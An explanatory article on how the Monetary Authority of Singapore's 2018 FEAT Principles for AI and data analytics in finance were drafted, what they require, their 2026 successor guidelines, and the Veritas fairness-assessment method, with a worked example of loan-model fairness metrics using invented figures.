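# How Singapore's 2018 FEAT Principles for AI in finance led to the Veritas Initiative

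## How the principles were drafted in 2018

The FEAT Principles are 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for firms that use artificial intelligence and data analytics in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published them on 12 November 2018. MAS had developed the principles that year with a committee of ten people, most of them from banks and other financial firms. It issued them as guidance for firms to consider when they write or revise their own internal rules, but did not say how a firm could check that a particular system met the principles. In November 2019, MAS announced Veritas, a consortium that was to develop methods and open source software for checking this.

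### MAS and the technologies at issue

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) does several jobs that other countries often give to separate bodies. As central bank, it conducts monetary policy and manages Singapore's exchange rate and foreign reserves. As regulator, it supervises banks, insurers, capital market intermediaries, financial advisers and stock exchanges, and is responsible for sound market conduct and investor education. *New S$27 million grant to promote Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (MAS, 2017) describes how MAS also works with the industry to build up Singapore as an international financial centre and helps firms adopt new technology. MAS, which issued the FEAT Principles, therefore had to supervise how banks used AI while encouraging them to use more of it.

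MAS uses the term AIDA for artificial intelligence and data analytics together. The 2017 release lists machine learning, text analytics, neural networks and predictive analytics, so the term covers fairly simple statistical models as well as the newest ones. A bank uses AIDA when it scores a loan applicant on the repayment records of earlier borrowers, picks customers for a marketing offer, or flags a card payment that looks like fraud. The principles cover AIDA-driven decisions, meaning decisions on financial products or services that AIDA makes or helps to make. A loan refusal counts even if a member of staff signs it, as long as a model's score contributed to the decision.

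Banks use AIDA for many tasks that don't involve customers' applications. In Capgemini's *Leveraging the Power of Ethical and Transparent AI for Business Transformation*, Paul Cobban, chief data and transformation officer at the Singapore bank DBS, explained that the bank used data to predict which of its cash machines would break down next. If that model is wrong, a machine goes out of service. Cobban said that assessing people for credit was a different issue and needed human judgement.

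### Why MAS acted

By 2018, financial firms were well past experimenting with AI. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) reported that leading banks were using machine learning in marketing, sales, trading, risk and compliance, and that insurers had been quick to adopt it for underwriting, claims and customer segmentation. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, advertised its own AI advice in the same paper, so it had some reason to present adoption as advanced. But the trade news site Finextra described the same trend in April 2018, with banks turning to AI for customer service and fraud prevention.

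MAS said it feared misuse. According to OpenGov Asia's summary, the FEAT document warned that the effects of misuse would become more widespread and would spread quickly. A faulty scoring model can harm everyone who applies to the bank, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants they deal with.

Public concern about privacy and security may have helped the project. XBRL International's *Establishing Ethics, Best Practices for AI* (2018) mentioned the MAS project alongside a run of headlines about large technology companies' failings in both areas, and Burroughes (2018), in *Singapore Pushes For Responsible AI, Big Data Use*, also noted concern about client privacy. These are journalists' remarks on the background and do not establish a cause. MAS's announcements of April and November 2018 cite no case of a bank's model harming a customer.

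MAS was also paying firms to adopt AIDA faster. In November 2017 its managing director, Ravi Menon, launched a S$27 million grant scheme. It offered to cover up to half the cost of an AIDA project at a financial institution based in Singapore, and up to 70% of the cost of an eligible research project with a clear use in the country's financial sector. Financial institutions had to consider a project's effect on their workforce and plan staff training. The release announcing these terms contains no comparable condition about customers.

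A year later Menon reported more than 30 applications. By then MAS had also called for research proposals on several topics, including explainable AI, the study of how to show why a model produced a given result. In *Singapore FinTech*, the speech that introduced the FEAT Principles, Menon (2018) linked the two efforts. Menon argued that people had deep concerns about privacy, security and the ethical use of data, and that there would be no consensus for using the technology at all unless MAS and the industry dealt with those concerns. Menon also described responsible use as a condition for data to flow freely between countries, and criticised governments that require firms to keep data at home.

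A regulator that needs applicants for a grant scheme arguably has a motive to keep its demands light. The industry's answer is that early rules for a young technology are easy to get wrong. Cobban called MAS's approach sensible because it began with discussion and guidelines and left binding regulation until there was feedback on how these worked, though as a bank executive he could be expected to prefer that order. PwC told clients that the principles could serve as a rough blueprint for regulation that might still be a few years away. The grant helps to explain why MAS chose guidance and wanted the adopters involved in writing it, but it does not show that MAS weakened anything.

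### From April to November 2018

MAS announced the project on 2 April 2018. In its release, which appears in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018), MAS promised a guide with "key principles and best practices" by the end of the year, for every segment of the financial sector including FinTech firms (young companies that sell financial services through new technology). It also named the members of a Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency (FEAT) Committee, which would "co-create" the guide with MAS. The four headings of the later principles were thus in place before MAS consulted the wider industry, though consultation could still change the content under them.

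MAS planned to seek feedback on the proposed guide from the industry in the second quarter of 2018; its release does not mention the general public. BLG's *Regulators Turn Eye to AI, Data Analytics and Robo-Advice* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, covered the plan alongside a report that Hong Kong's securities regulator had published five days before MAS's announcement.

MAS also said that it was working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for Singapore's telecommunications and media sectors, towards a common understanding of AI governance across the economy. This was a practical need because a bank that uses customers' data also has to follow Singapore's general data protection law. According to PwC, in June 2018 Singapore set up an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, and the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the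 data protection law, issued a discussion paper on AI and personal data. The paper concentrated on explainable, transparent and fair decisions, which were similar to the topics the FEAT Committee was covering for finance.

The finished principles came out on 12 November 2018 at the Singapore FinTech Festival, which drew close to 40,000 people that year. In the opening speech, Menon listed six things that a FinTech industry needs and presented the principles under the fourth, data governance. Menon said that firms must be able to explain what their algorithms produce and that humans remain accountable for AI-driven decisions. Menon also called the principles a "living document" that MAS and the industry would keep updating as they learned more.

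### Who sat on the FEAT Committee

The April release gives the Committee's members as follows.

| Member | Position in April 2018 |
|---|---|
| David Hardoon (co-chair) | Chief Data Officer, MAS |
| Hsieh Fu Hua (co-chair) | Co-founder and adviser, PrimePartners; former chairman of the UOB banking group |
| V K Rajah (special adviser) | Senior Counsel, Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| Teo Swee Lian (adviser) | Non-executive director, SingTel and Avanda Investment Management |
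| Raymond Au | Chief Data Scientist and Head of Asia Lab, Allianz |
| Paul Cobban | Chief Data and Transformation Officer, DBS |
| Shameek Kundu | Chief Data Officer, Standard Chartered Bank |
| Richard Lowe | Chief Data Officer, UOB |
| Donald MacDonald | Head of Group Customer Analytics and Decisioning, OCBC Bank |
| Kelvin Tan | Head of FinTech and Data, SGX (the Singapore Exchange) |

Four of the ten members worked for banks, one for an insurer and one for the stock exchange. Hsieh had chaired a bank, and Teo sat on the board of an investment manager. Hardoon, who represented the regulator, and Rajah, a lawyer, were the only members whose listed positions were outside the industry. Seven members, including Hardoon, ran data or analytics work for their employers. They would have known how a scoring model works and what a bank could realistically document about it.

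The list includes no consumer body and nobody from a university or a FinTech start-up, although the guide was to cover FinTech firms. Nobody involved had the job of representing loan applicants who wanted to contest a refusal, unless one counts MAS, whose duties include sound conduct towards customers. Firms that help write the guidance they will have to follow have an interest in leaving themselves discretion. That interest probably played some part here, but this does not establish that the members used their positions to pursue it.

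MAS also considered views from outside the Committee. The release of 12 November, in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), lists financial institutions, industry associations, FinTech firms, technology providers and academia as contributors. This partly makes up for the gaps in the membership, since academics and technology providers look at a model from a different position than the bank that profits from it. But consumer groups are missing from this list as well. The release also does not describe what any contributor asked for or what MAS changed in response, so the influence of the outside views is hard to judge.

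Sources conflict on whether DBS helped formulate the principles. *MAS, financial institutions form Veritas to build trust in AI* (Tan, 2019), a November 2019 article in the business weekly The Edge Singapore, says DBS was the only local bank that did not take part. However, MAS's April list names Cobban of DBS. A report by Burroughes two days after the announcement also names Cobban, but it relied on MAS's statement and so is not independent confirmation.

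MAS's November release has no new list of members, and its footnote on the Committee links back to the April announcement, so it does not settle the matter. Later accounts name contributors only from other banks. IBF's *Donald MacDonald*, a profile from Singapore's Institute of Banking and Finance, credits MacDonald of OCBC with working on the principles, and SCAI's *Shameek KUNDU*, a conference biography, calls Kundu one of their authors. In the interview with Capgemini, Cobban described FEAT as a document that MAS had issued and that DBS used as the foundation for its internal rules, and did not mention having helped to write it.

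That silence fits Tan's version slightly better, but people often leave things out of interviews. DBS may have dropped out between April and November, or Tan may have made a mistake; the article gives no source for the statement. The record supports that MAS appointed a DBS executive to the Committee at the start, but how much that executive contributed is unknown.

### The claim to be first

At the festival, Menon said of the principles, "I'm told this is the first of its kind in the world", referring to a regulator and an industry coming together to set guidance on the responsible use of AI and data analytics (AIDA). A week later, *Meet FEAT* (2018), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reported that the principles "are believed to be" the first AIDA guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator. IBF's later profile of MacDonald states without qualification that FEAT was the first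 regulatory framework of its sort in financial services anywhere.

Governments had written about the ethics of AI before November 2018. PwC listed China's national AI plan of July 2017, which touched on ethical norms, and a European Commission communication of April 2018 that covered ethical principles, accountability and transparency. PwC also noted that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already gave people rights to information about automated decisions similar to those in the FEAT Principles. The claim, if it holds, therefore applies only to guidance written by a financial regulator for its own sector.

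Most of the well-known general statements of AI principles came in 2019, the year after FEAT. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides from an MAS official (Li, 2021), includes a timeline that begins with FEAT and continues with IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019. Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI followed in February, the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April, the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) in May and China's governance principles in June. Australia's AI ethics framework and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's high-level principles followed in November. Because the timeline comes from MAS and starts with MAS's own principles, it cannot prove that nobody published any earlier, but it does show how few finished models the FEAT Committee had to copy from. Of the seven texts it lists for 2019, only Hong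 Kong's came from a financial regulator, a year after Singapore's.

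## What the FEAT Principles ask of a financial firm

The 14 principles fit on one page and come in four groups: fairness (Principles 1 to 4), ethics (5 and 6), accountability (7 to 11) and transparency (12 to 14). FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on access to finance, reprints them all in an annex. Each principle is a single sentence about what should be true inside the firm, or between the firm and the data subject, the person a decision is about. Gradient Institute's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, a page by a research body that later helped develop methods for applying the principles, calls them "aspirational ethical properties" of an AI system.

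A hypothetical case illustrates what the FEAT Principles involve. A self-employed taxi driver, aged 61, applies to a bank in Singapore for a loan to renovate a flat. The bank scores the application with a model it bought from a software company. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, and an employee signs the refusal.

### Fairness: Principles 1 to 4

The model uses the driver's age, a personal attribute, so under Principle 2 the bank should be able to justify using it. The bank might explain that the repayments would continue past the age when most people stop working. Principle 2 does not ban any attribute outright, so a bank with a good enough reason can use age, gender or any other personal attribute unless a law forbids it.

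Principle 1 concerns the results of AIDA-driven decisions, which should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify them. Deleting age from the model would address Principle 2 but might not satisfy Principle 1. A model that gives extra points for a fixed monthly salary may still refuse older self-employed people more often than other applicants, and the bank would have to justify that too. Such a disadvantage is also difficult to measure.

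PwC pointed out in 2018 that the principles neither define "justified" nor give criteria for it, so each firm has to set its own in its internal rules. It also observed that firms use machine learning precisely to treat customers differently, dividing them into very small segments and offering each one something that suits it, which PwC considered good in itself. A flat ban on unequal treatment would have ruled out much of this, as well as lending according to risk. The word "justified" avoids that problem, but what Principles 1 and 2 require then depends on how each firm defines the word.

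Under Principle 3, the firm regularly reviews and validates its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias. The bank's model might have been trained on data about borrowers from ten years ago, when taxi drivers' incomes followed a different pattern, and a review should catch that. Deliberate bias falls under Principle 1 and needs a justification. Under Principle 4, the firm reviews the model's decisions to confirm that it behaves as designed and intended. If the bank meant to turn down the riskiest tenth of applicants and the model is turning down a third, the model is not working as intended, even if nobody has complained. Both principles call for regular reviews but set no interval.

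### Ethics: Principles 5 and 6

Under Principle 5, a firm's use of AIDA should be in line with its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct. Under Principle 6, AIDA-driven decisions should meet at least the same ethical standards as decisions made by people. If a bank forbids its loan officers to turn customers away just for being old, it should not let a model do so. PwC called this a pragmatic solution, since there was no globally recognised ethical framework for AI for MAS to refer to.

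The firm sets both standards itself. A bank with a vague code of conduct can satisfy Principle 5 with little effort, and Principle 6 requires at least what the bank already expects of its staff, but no more. The two principles prevent a bank from lowering its standards when it automates a decision, but they do little for the driver if those standards were already low.

### Accountability: Principles 7 to 11

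Three of the accountability principles apply within the firm. Under Principle 7, an "appropriate internal authority" approves the use of AIDA in decision-making. MAS did not specify who that should be, so one bank might give the task to its credit risk committee and another to the head of its lending department. Principle 8 makes the firm accountable for models from outside as well as its own, so the bank cannot send the driver to the software company for an answer. Under Principle 9, the firm proactively makes its management and board aware of how it uses AIDA.

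PwC advised firms to read these three alongside other MAS documents. In April 2018 MAS had begun consulting on guidelines about the accountability and conduct of individuals in financial firms, and it already had guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk. A bank that bought its scoring model from a vendor therefore already had some guidance to follow.

Under Principle 10, the bank gives data subjects channels to enquire about a decision, appeal against it and request a review. Under Principle 11, the reviewer takes into account any relevant, verified data that the applicant adds. The driver could send in tax assessments showing several years of steady earnings, which the model had missed because it used only the last few months of deposits.

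The bank largely decides what happens next. PwC found "very little guidance" on what kind of channel to provide, when an appeal should succeed, how detailed a review should be and what counts as verified and relevant data. The two principles also set no deadline, do not require a human reviewer and do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the firm. A bank could claim to follow Principle 11 whether it reran the same model with the corrected income or had an experienced loan officer review the whole file.

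### Transparency: Principles 12 to 14

Under Principle 12, firms should proactively tell data subjects that they use artificial intelligence and data analytics (AIDA), as part of their general communication, to increase public confidence. A paragraph on a bank's website or application form would probably be enough, though it would not tell an applicant what had happened to their particular application.

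The driver has to ask for an explanation of the decision. The bank then explains clearly what data it used and how the data affected the decision (Principle 13). A useful reply might be that the bank looked at deposits, card repayments and existing debts, and that irregular deposits lowered the score the most. The driver can also ask for a clear explanation of the decision's possible consequences (Principle 14), such as whether the refusal will count against a later application. The general notice matters because applicants who don't know that a model was involved are unlikely to ask for either explanation.

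PwC interpreted Principles 13 and 14 as calling for a non-technical explanation of a model's inputs and possible outcomes, but not of the intellectual property behind it. The driver would therefore learn which facts counted, but not the formula. PwC suggested that banks add simple simulation tools or clear explanations to their online lending services, and that insurers do the same for underwriting and claims. It also warned that following the two principles in full would require significant changes to the systems that customers use and potentially to the models themselves. A bank whose model is too complex to explain may have to replace it with a simpler one.

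### Materiality

A firm can adjust its internal requirements to the materiality of the decision, meaning how much is at stake.

If a model picks the wrong customers to email about a new savings account, the harm is small because they can delete the email. The head of marketing could reasonably approve this model, and a yearly check of its results might be enough. The driver's loan carries more risk, because a wrong refusal can upset someone's plans for years and the model may repeat the mistake across thousands of applications. For the loan model, a bank would want approval from a senior risk committee, independent testing before launch, frequent reviews and trained staff to handle appeals. These are examples of how controls could scale; the principles do not prescribe them.

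The firm decides how material each use of AI is, and the right rating is not always obvious. Suppose a bank uses a model to choose who receives an email offering a loan at a reduced rate, and the model rarely selects customers over 60. Those customers miss the chance of a cheaper loan, and they cannot appeal because they never learn that a decision was made. A bank that rates all marketing as low materiality would overlook this harm.

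### Legal standing in 2018

The FEAT document describes itself as non-prescriptive. Its examples are illustrations, not requirements, and existing law still applies. A bank that refused to explain a decision would depart from Principle 13, but that alone would not break a binding rule. If the refusal also breached Singapore's data protection law, the bank could not use the principles as a defence.

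One objective of the FEAT document is to help firms put governance of AIDA into practice in their own context, according to *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

This design makes sense because firms use AI in different ways and the technology changes. An insurer that prices policies, an asset manager that gives automated investment advice and a bank that sends out emails do not need the same controls, and a single detailed rule would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A rulebook written around the scoring models of 2018 would have needed rewriting once banks began to use generative AI, which produces text and other content. Principle 8 applies without amendment to a language model from an outside supplier, just as it did to an older scoring model.

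The drawback is that two firms can read the same principle differently. One bank may decide that age is a justified input because it helps to predict default. Another may also require proof that no less sensitive input would predict almost as well, and may drop age after finding one. The first bank could then refuse the driver a loan and the second could approve it, although both follow Principle 2 as they understand it. The driver cannot know which reading a bank has adopted, and MAS has no common measure for comparing them. This drawback was probably acceptable in a first text on a fast-moving technology, but it mostly affected applicants, while firms benefited from the flexibility.

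### The Guidelines of October 2026

MAS moved towards firmer demands seven years later. On 13 November 2025 it opened a consultation on Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which would set out its "supervisory expectations", according to its release, published by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The draft built on MAS's 2024 review of how major banks used AI, as Fintech News Singapore reported, and on discussions with financial institutions. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026.

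The FEAT Principles continue to apply alongside the Guidelines. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft, said the Guidelines complement the principles. Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025) called the new expectations more rigorous.

A supervisory expectation is something MAS looks for when it supervises a firm. Failing to follow MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses how risky an institution is. A bank that did not meet an expectation would therefore have to explain why to MAS, whereas in 2018 MAS had only asked firms to consider the principles.

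The new guidelines also differ from the FEAT Principles in content. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations: firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life cycle, manage the risks from third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. Some of these expectations develop the 2018 text. Under Principle 9, a firm only had to make its board aware of AIDA. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the board and senior management should now oversee AI risks effectively, which includes setting the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take). The successor to Principle 8 makes firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate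 or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

Other parts of the draft are new. Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide that covered the draft, describes a requirement to keep an accurate and comprehensive inventory of all a firm's AI use cases. None of the 14 principles requires such a list. It would include AI that makes no decisions about customers, such as the cash machine model at DBS. According to MLex (2025), the draft also contained controls ranging from data management to testing and human oversight, and it covered generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

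The taxi driver benefits from this only indirectly, through a bank that keeps better track of its models. The four main expectations concern how a firm manages its own risk and do not mention appeals or explanations for customers, so Principles 10 to 14 still matter to a rejected applicant.

Firms also keep much discretion. The draft tied the strength of controls to how material the firm judged the risk to be, much as the 2018 Principles did. Lexplosion Solutions, a compliance company, explained that firms for which AI was integral to the business would need comprehensive measures, while others would need only basic policies. MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, which is unsurprising if most of them were firms that would have to comply.

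Even so, Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* found enough detailed controls in the draft that many firms would probably face a major effort to comply, though it judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act. Linklaters is a law firm that advises on such work, but MAS's own timetable also suggests that the work will be considerable. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, as Linklaters noted. The final version gives firms until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and capabilities, according to the timeline of Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

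As of December 2026, no part of the Guidelines has taken effect. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

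## Why a bank could not check a loan model against the principles alone

When MAS announced Veritas in November 2019, an article in The Edge Singapore pointed out two gaps in the FEAT Principles. MAS had set no minimum threshold, and firms had no way to evaluate a system or verify that it complied. Principle 1, for example, opposes systematically disadvantaging people unless the firm can justify it. A bank could agree with that principle and still not know whether its loan model complied.

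McCalman (2021) wrote in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that researchers had developed many fairness metrics, which compare how a model treats two or more groups of people, but that the principles did not help a bank choose among them. McCalman's employer, Gradient Institute, helped write the assessment method that Veritas later published, so McCalman had a reason to stress the need for such a method, but a small calculation also supports the point.

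### An invented loan model

The bank and all the figures in this example are invented. Two groups, each of 1,000 people, apply for loans. Group A could be younger people with a salary, and group B could be self-employed people over 60, like the taxi driver. If the bank lent to everyone, 800 people in group A and 500 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

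| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and the model approves them | 90% of 800 = 720 | 90% of 500 = 450 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves them | 20% of 200 = 40 | 20% of 500 = 100 |
| All approvals | 720 + 40 = 760 | 450 + 100 = 550 |
| Approval rate | 760 / 1,000 = 76% | 550 / 1,000 = 55% |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 720 / 760 = 94.7% | 450 / 550 = 81.8% |

Whether this model treats group B fairly depends on which rows of the table the bank compares.

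### Fairness metrics and their conflict

A model satisfies statistical parity if it approves the same share of each group. The invented model fails because its approval rate is 21 percentage points lower for group B. Statistical parity does not depend on whether the applicants would have repaid.

Equal odds, also known as separation, requires that both groups have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same approval rate among people who would not. The model passes exactly, because in each group it approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore also passes equal opportunity, a weaker version that covers only the people who would repay.

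Sufficiency requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. The model fails this test by about 13 points, and this time group A has grounds to complain, because the bank is accepting riskier borrowers from group B and arguably holding group A to a stricter standard.

A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict. In group A, four people would repay for every one who would not. The model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so the ratio among approved applicants is 4.5 times as high, or 18 to 1. Group B starts at 1 to 1 and ends at 4.5 to 1. If the model has the same error rates in both groups and approves some people who would not repay, the final ratios can match only if the starting ratios do.

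The bank could raise the cut-off for group B until approved applicants in that group repaid as reliably as those in group A. Suppose the model then approved 270 of the 500 people in group B who would repay and 15 of the 500 who would not. Of the 285 people approved, 270 (94.7%) would repay, and the model would satisfy sufficiency. But it would now approve only 54% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 90% in group A.

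Equal approval rates would have a different drawback. To approve 76% of group B, the bank would have to lend to 760 people. At most 500 of them would repay, so even a model that made no avoidable errors would leave at least 260 with a debt they could not pay. If the bank instead cut group A's approval rate to 55%, it would turn away at least 250 people who would have repaid.

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) counted more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine learning literature, some of them mathematically incompatible, and found no consensus on which to prefer. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) recommended equal odds for lending, because statistical parity may lead banks to lend to people who cannot repay, and a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one the bank refuses. They also tested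 methods for making models fairer on seven credit datasets, and found that a model could approximately satisfy several criteria at once at a relatively low cost in profit. The conflict may therefore be milder in practice than in the invented example, where the groups' repayment rates are 30 points apart.

Their recommendation is reasonable, but equal odds, the one metric this model passes, is hard to check. As Hurlin and colleagues noted, a lender observes repayment only for the people it lent to. The invented bank refuses 690 applicants, 130 of whom would have repaid (80 in group A and 50 in group B), but it has no record of which ones. It can calculate approval rates and repayment among approved applicants from its own files, but it can only estimate the 90% and 20%.

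MAS did not specify what "systematically disadvantaged" means in Principle 1. It could refer to a lower approval rate, a higher chance of a mistaken refusal, or a loan that is more likely to end in default, so the principle fits metrics based on any of these.

### How large a gap is systematic, and what justifies it

If the bank settles on approval rates, it still has to decide whether a gap of 21 points is too much. Hurlin and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 21 points is far too large to be luck. With 20 in each group, 15 approvals against 11 would be nearly the same gap and could easily be luck. With a million in each, the test would detect a gap of half a point, which few people would call unfair, so someone still has to decide whether a real gap matters.

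United States guidelines of 1978 on hiring, which Hurlin and colleagues cited, set a numerical threshold known as the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. In the invented model, group B's approval rate (55%) is 72% of group A's (76%), so the model would fall short if the rule applied to loans. The bank would have to approve at least 608 people in group B to reach 80%. The threshold is arbitrary, and Hurlin and colleagues regarded such rules as inferior to a proper test, but an employer at least knows in advance when it will have to explain itself, whereas a bank in Singapore had no such figure.

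The invented bank's obvious justification for the gap is that fewer people in group B would repay. A critic could answer that the model treats people as members of a risky group when half of them are good borrowers, or that the gap reflects how banks have treated the group in the past. Principle 1 contains no test for deciding between the bank and the critic.

A bank can also shrink a gap by choosing which applicants to compare. Conditional statistical parity, another definition that Hurlin and colleagues described, compares only applicants who are alike in features such as income and employment. This is often sensible, since two groups may differ in income for reasons unrelated to the bank. But if the model gives extra points for a fixed monthly salary, and the bank compares salaried people only with other salaried people, the effect of those points on the taxi driver disappears from the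 result. Hurlin and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of features is an issue for this metric.

### The dilemma over personal attributes

The bank cannot calculate any of these metrics without knowing who belongs to which group. If it has never recorded applicants' gender, it cannot tell whether its model approves fewer women. Yet Principle 2 requires a firm to justify using personal attributes such as gender.

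Read literally, Principle 2 covers only attributes that a firm uses as inputs. A bank could therefore keep gender out of the model and hold it separately for testing. Hurlin and colleagues tested models this way on a database of retail borrowers. Models that used gender as an input failed their fairness tests. Without gender, most of the models passed on every metric, but some of the more complex ones still failed. A complex model can combine income, sector and employment history into a substitute for gender. The results also varied greatly with the settings that control how a model learns, so retraining a model with different settings may turn a pass into a failure, even without new data.

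Even with separate storage, the bank has to ask applicants for information that it promises not to use in the decision, and some of them will doubt the promise. It also has to comply with data protection law. A cautious bank might prefer not to collect this information, which would keep personal attributes out of its model but leave it unable to check the model against Principle 1.

Leaving out an attribute can also hurt the group the bank wants to protect. CNPLaw's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (2021) described a simulated case study by HSBC on marketing unsecured loans. Foreign nationals had historically had a lower approval rate, and HSBC found that the system would reject more of them if it ignored nationality. Because the case was simulated by a bank that helped develop the Veritas method, it does not show how often this happens with real customers.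 Hurlin and colleagues gave a similar example from car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving record, so an insurer that charges both the same overcharges women.

Both examples could justify an input under Principle 2, but the justification depends on comparing the model with and without the attribute. The principles do not require a bank to make this comparison.

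### The five-part assessment method

Veritas published its method for assessing fairness in January 2021. According to McCalman, it consists of 18 questions with extensive guidance. The people who design, develop and operate a system answer the questions, and an independent assessor then judges how far the system aligns with the four fairness principles.

The questions fall into five parts, A to E. In Part A, the bank describes the system's objectives and context, which gives it a basis for the missing choice of metric. McCalman explained that a bank should first identify the harms and benefits a system may cause and the people it may affect, then derive its metrics from those. If the invented bank decides that the worst harm is refusing someone who would have repaid, it has a reason to use equal opportunity. If it worries more about leaving people in debt, it would look at repayment among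 the applicants it approves.

Part B deals with unintended bias in the data and the model. Principle 3 already called for reviews of both to minimise such bias, but it did not describe how to look for it. In the loan example, the reviewer could ask whether the training data contain enough older self-employed borrowers, and whether the bank's past refusals have distorted those data. Hurlin and colleagues later developed a technique that would help. It gives every applicant the same value for one input, such as age, and repeats the fairness test. If a model that failed the test now passes, that input was contributing to the failure.

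In Part C, the bank measures disadvantage, which provides the check on Principle 1 that the principles themselves lacked. The calculation in the table above would belong in this part. The metric does not have to be a standard one. Gradient Institute, HSBC and an insurer's innovation lab worked on the marketing case studies, and McCalman described one that used synthetic data and concerned a system for promoting a personal loan. The team reasoned that a marketing system bears some responsibility for what happens to people who would not otherwise have taken the loan. They therefore measured how much the marketing raised the default rate, overall and for groups at particular risk, compared with customers who came to the bank on their own.

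Part D applies Principle 2, which covers the justification for using personal attributes. The invented bank could train its model with and without age and report how accuracy and the gap between the groups change. If including age barely improves the predictions but widens the gap, the bank will struggle to defend using it.

Part E, the last part, covers monitoring. Principles 3 and 4 set out the aims of regular reviews but do not specify what a bank should track. CNPLaw reported that, for its marketing case, HSBC suggested analysing the system before each campaign, monitoring its output during the campaign, and having senior managers review the results afterwards. A loan model runs all year, so a bank would need to adapt this approach, perhaps by recalculating its metrics every quarter.

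The method gives a bank a way to verify its model but sets no minimum threshold. Li's *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* shows the choice of metrics as a separate step in the assessment, where the firm records its choices and reasons. McCalman called this asking the owners of a system to "stake a claim". Two banks could follow the method and reach opposite results on the invented model. One could pass it by choosing equal odds and tolerating a difference of two points, while the other could fail it by requiring group B's approval rate to be at least 80% of group A's.

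McCalman defended this freedom by arguing that people can reasonably disagree about fairness. An employer can set quotas for women or hide applicants' gender from recruiters. Both policies have serious supporters, but they lead to different hires. A single metric for the whole industry would impose one ethical view on systems with very different purposes. This is a good argument against one metric for everything, but a weaker one against a common standard for a single decision that many banks make in much the same way, such as approving a personal loan.

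The firm also decides how thoroughly to assess each system. A large bank may have hundreds of models, so the method recommends more detail for those that are complex, highly autonomous, likely to cause serious harm if wrong, or used on many people. A model that only informs future research might be exempt. It is unclear how independent the assessor has to be. Li's slides describe a self-assessment report with feedback from internal stakeholders, which suggests the assessor may be a colleague of the people who built the model.

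### MAS's review of 2022

On 30 June 2022, MAS published a paper on how firms were implementing the fairness principles. According to Deloitte, a consulting firm, the review behind the paper took place in 2021 and covered selected banks and insurers. MAS examined the firms' policies and governance frameworks, and how well these worked in actual uses of AI, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022). This was a stronger check than asking firms whether they had a policy, because the team behind a bank's loan model may not follow the bank's fairness policy.

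The paper contained observations, recommendations, good practices and illustrative examples. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, it recommended that firms consider the scope and materiality of their AI models and calibrate their fairness assessments accordingly. This matches the Veritas method's advice to spend the most effort on the riskiest systems. IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, quoted MAS as saying that work on AI in the sector "is ongoing".

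These summaries show that MAS examined real systems and found points to advise on. They do not report how many firms fell short or how large any gap between groups of customers was, and they are not evidence that the loan models of Singapore's banks were fair or unfair.

MAS does not appear to have set a threshold since then. Xinhua listed four key expectations for the Guidelines of October 2026, and none of them sets a limit on differences between groups.

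### Whether a number adds false precision

A sceptic could object to the whole exercise because fairness is a moral question, and reporting a gap of 12.9 points makes the answer look more exact than it is. The bank made the contestable decisions earlier, when it chose which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap to tolerate. A manager who reads only "equal odds: passed" may not realise that the result depends on those value judgements.

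McCalman conceded much of this. Most standard metrics treat all harms as equal, although a cancelled credit card may be a nuisance to a wealthy customer and a disaster for someone short of money. McCalman also thought mathematics could not capture something like mental anguish, and called weighing a wrongly refused loan against the benefit of receiving one an unsolved problem.

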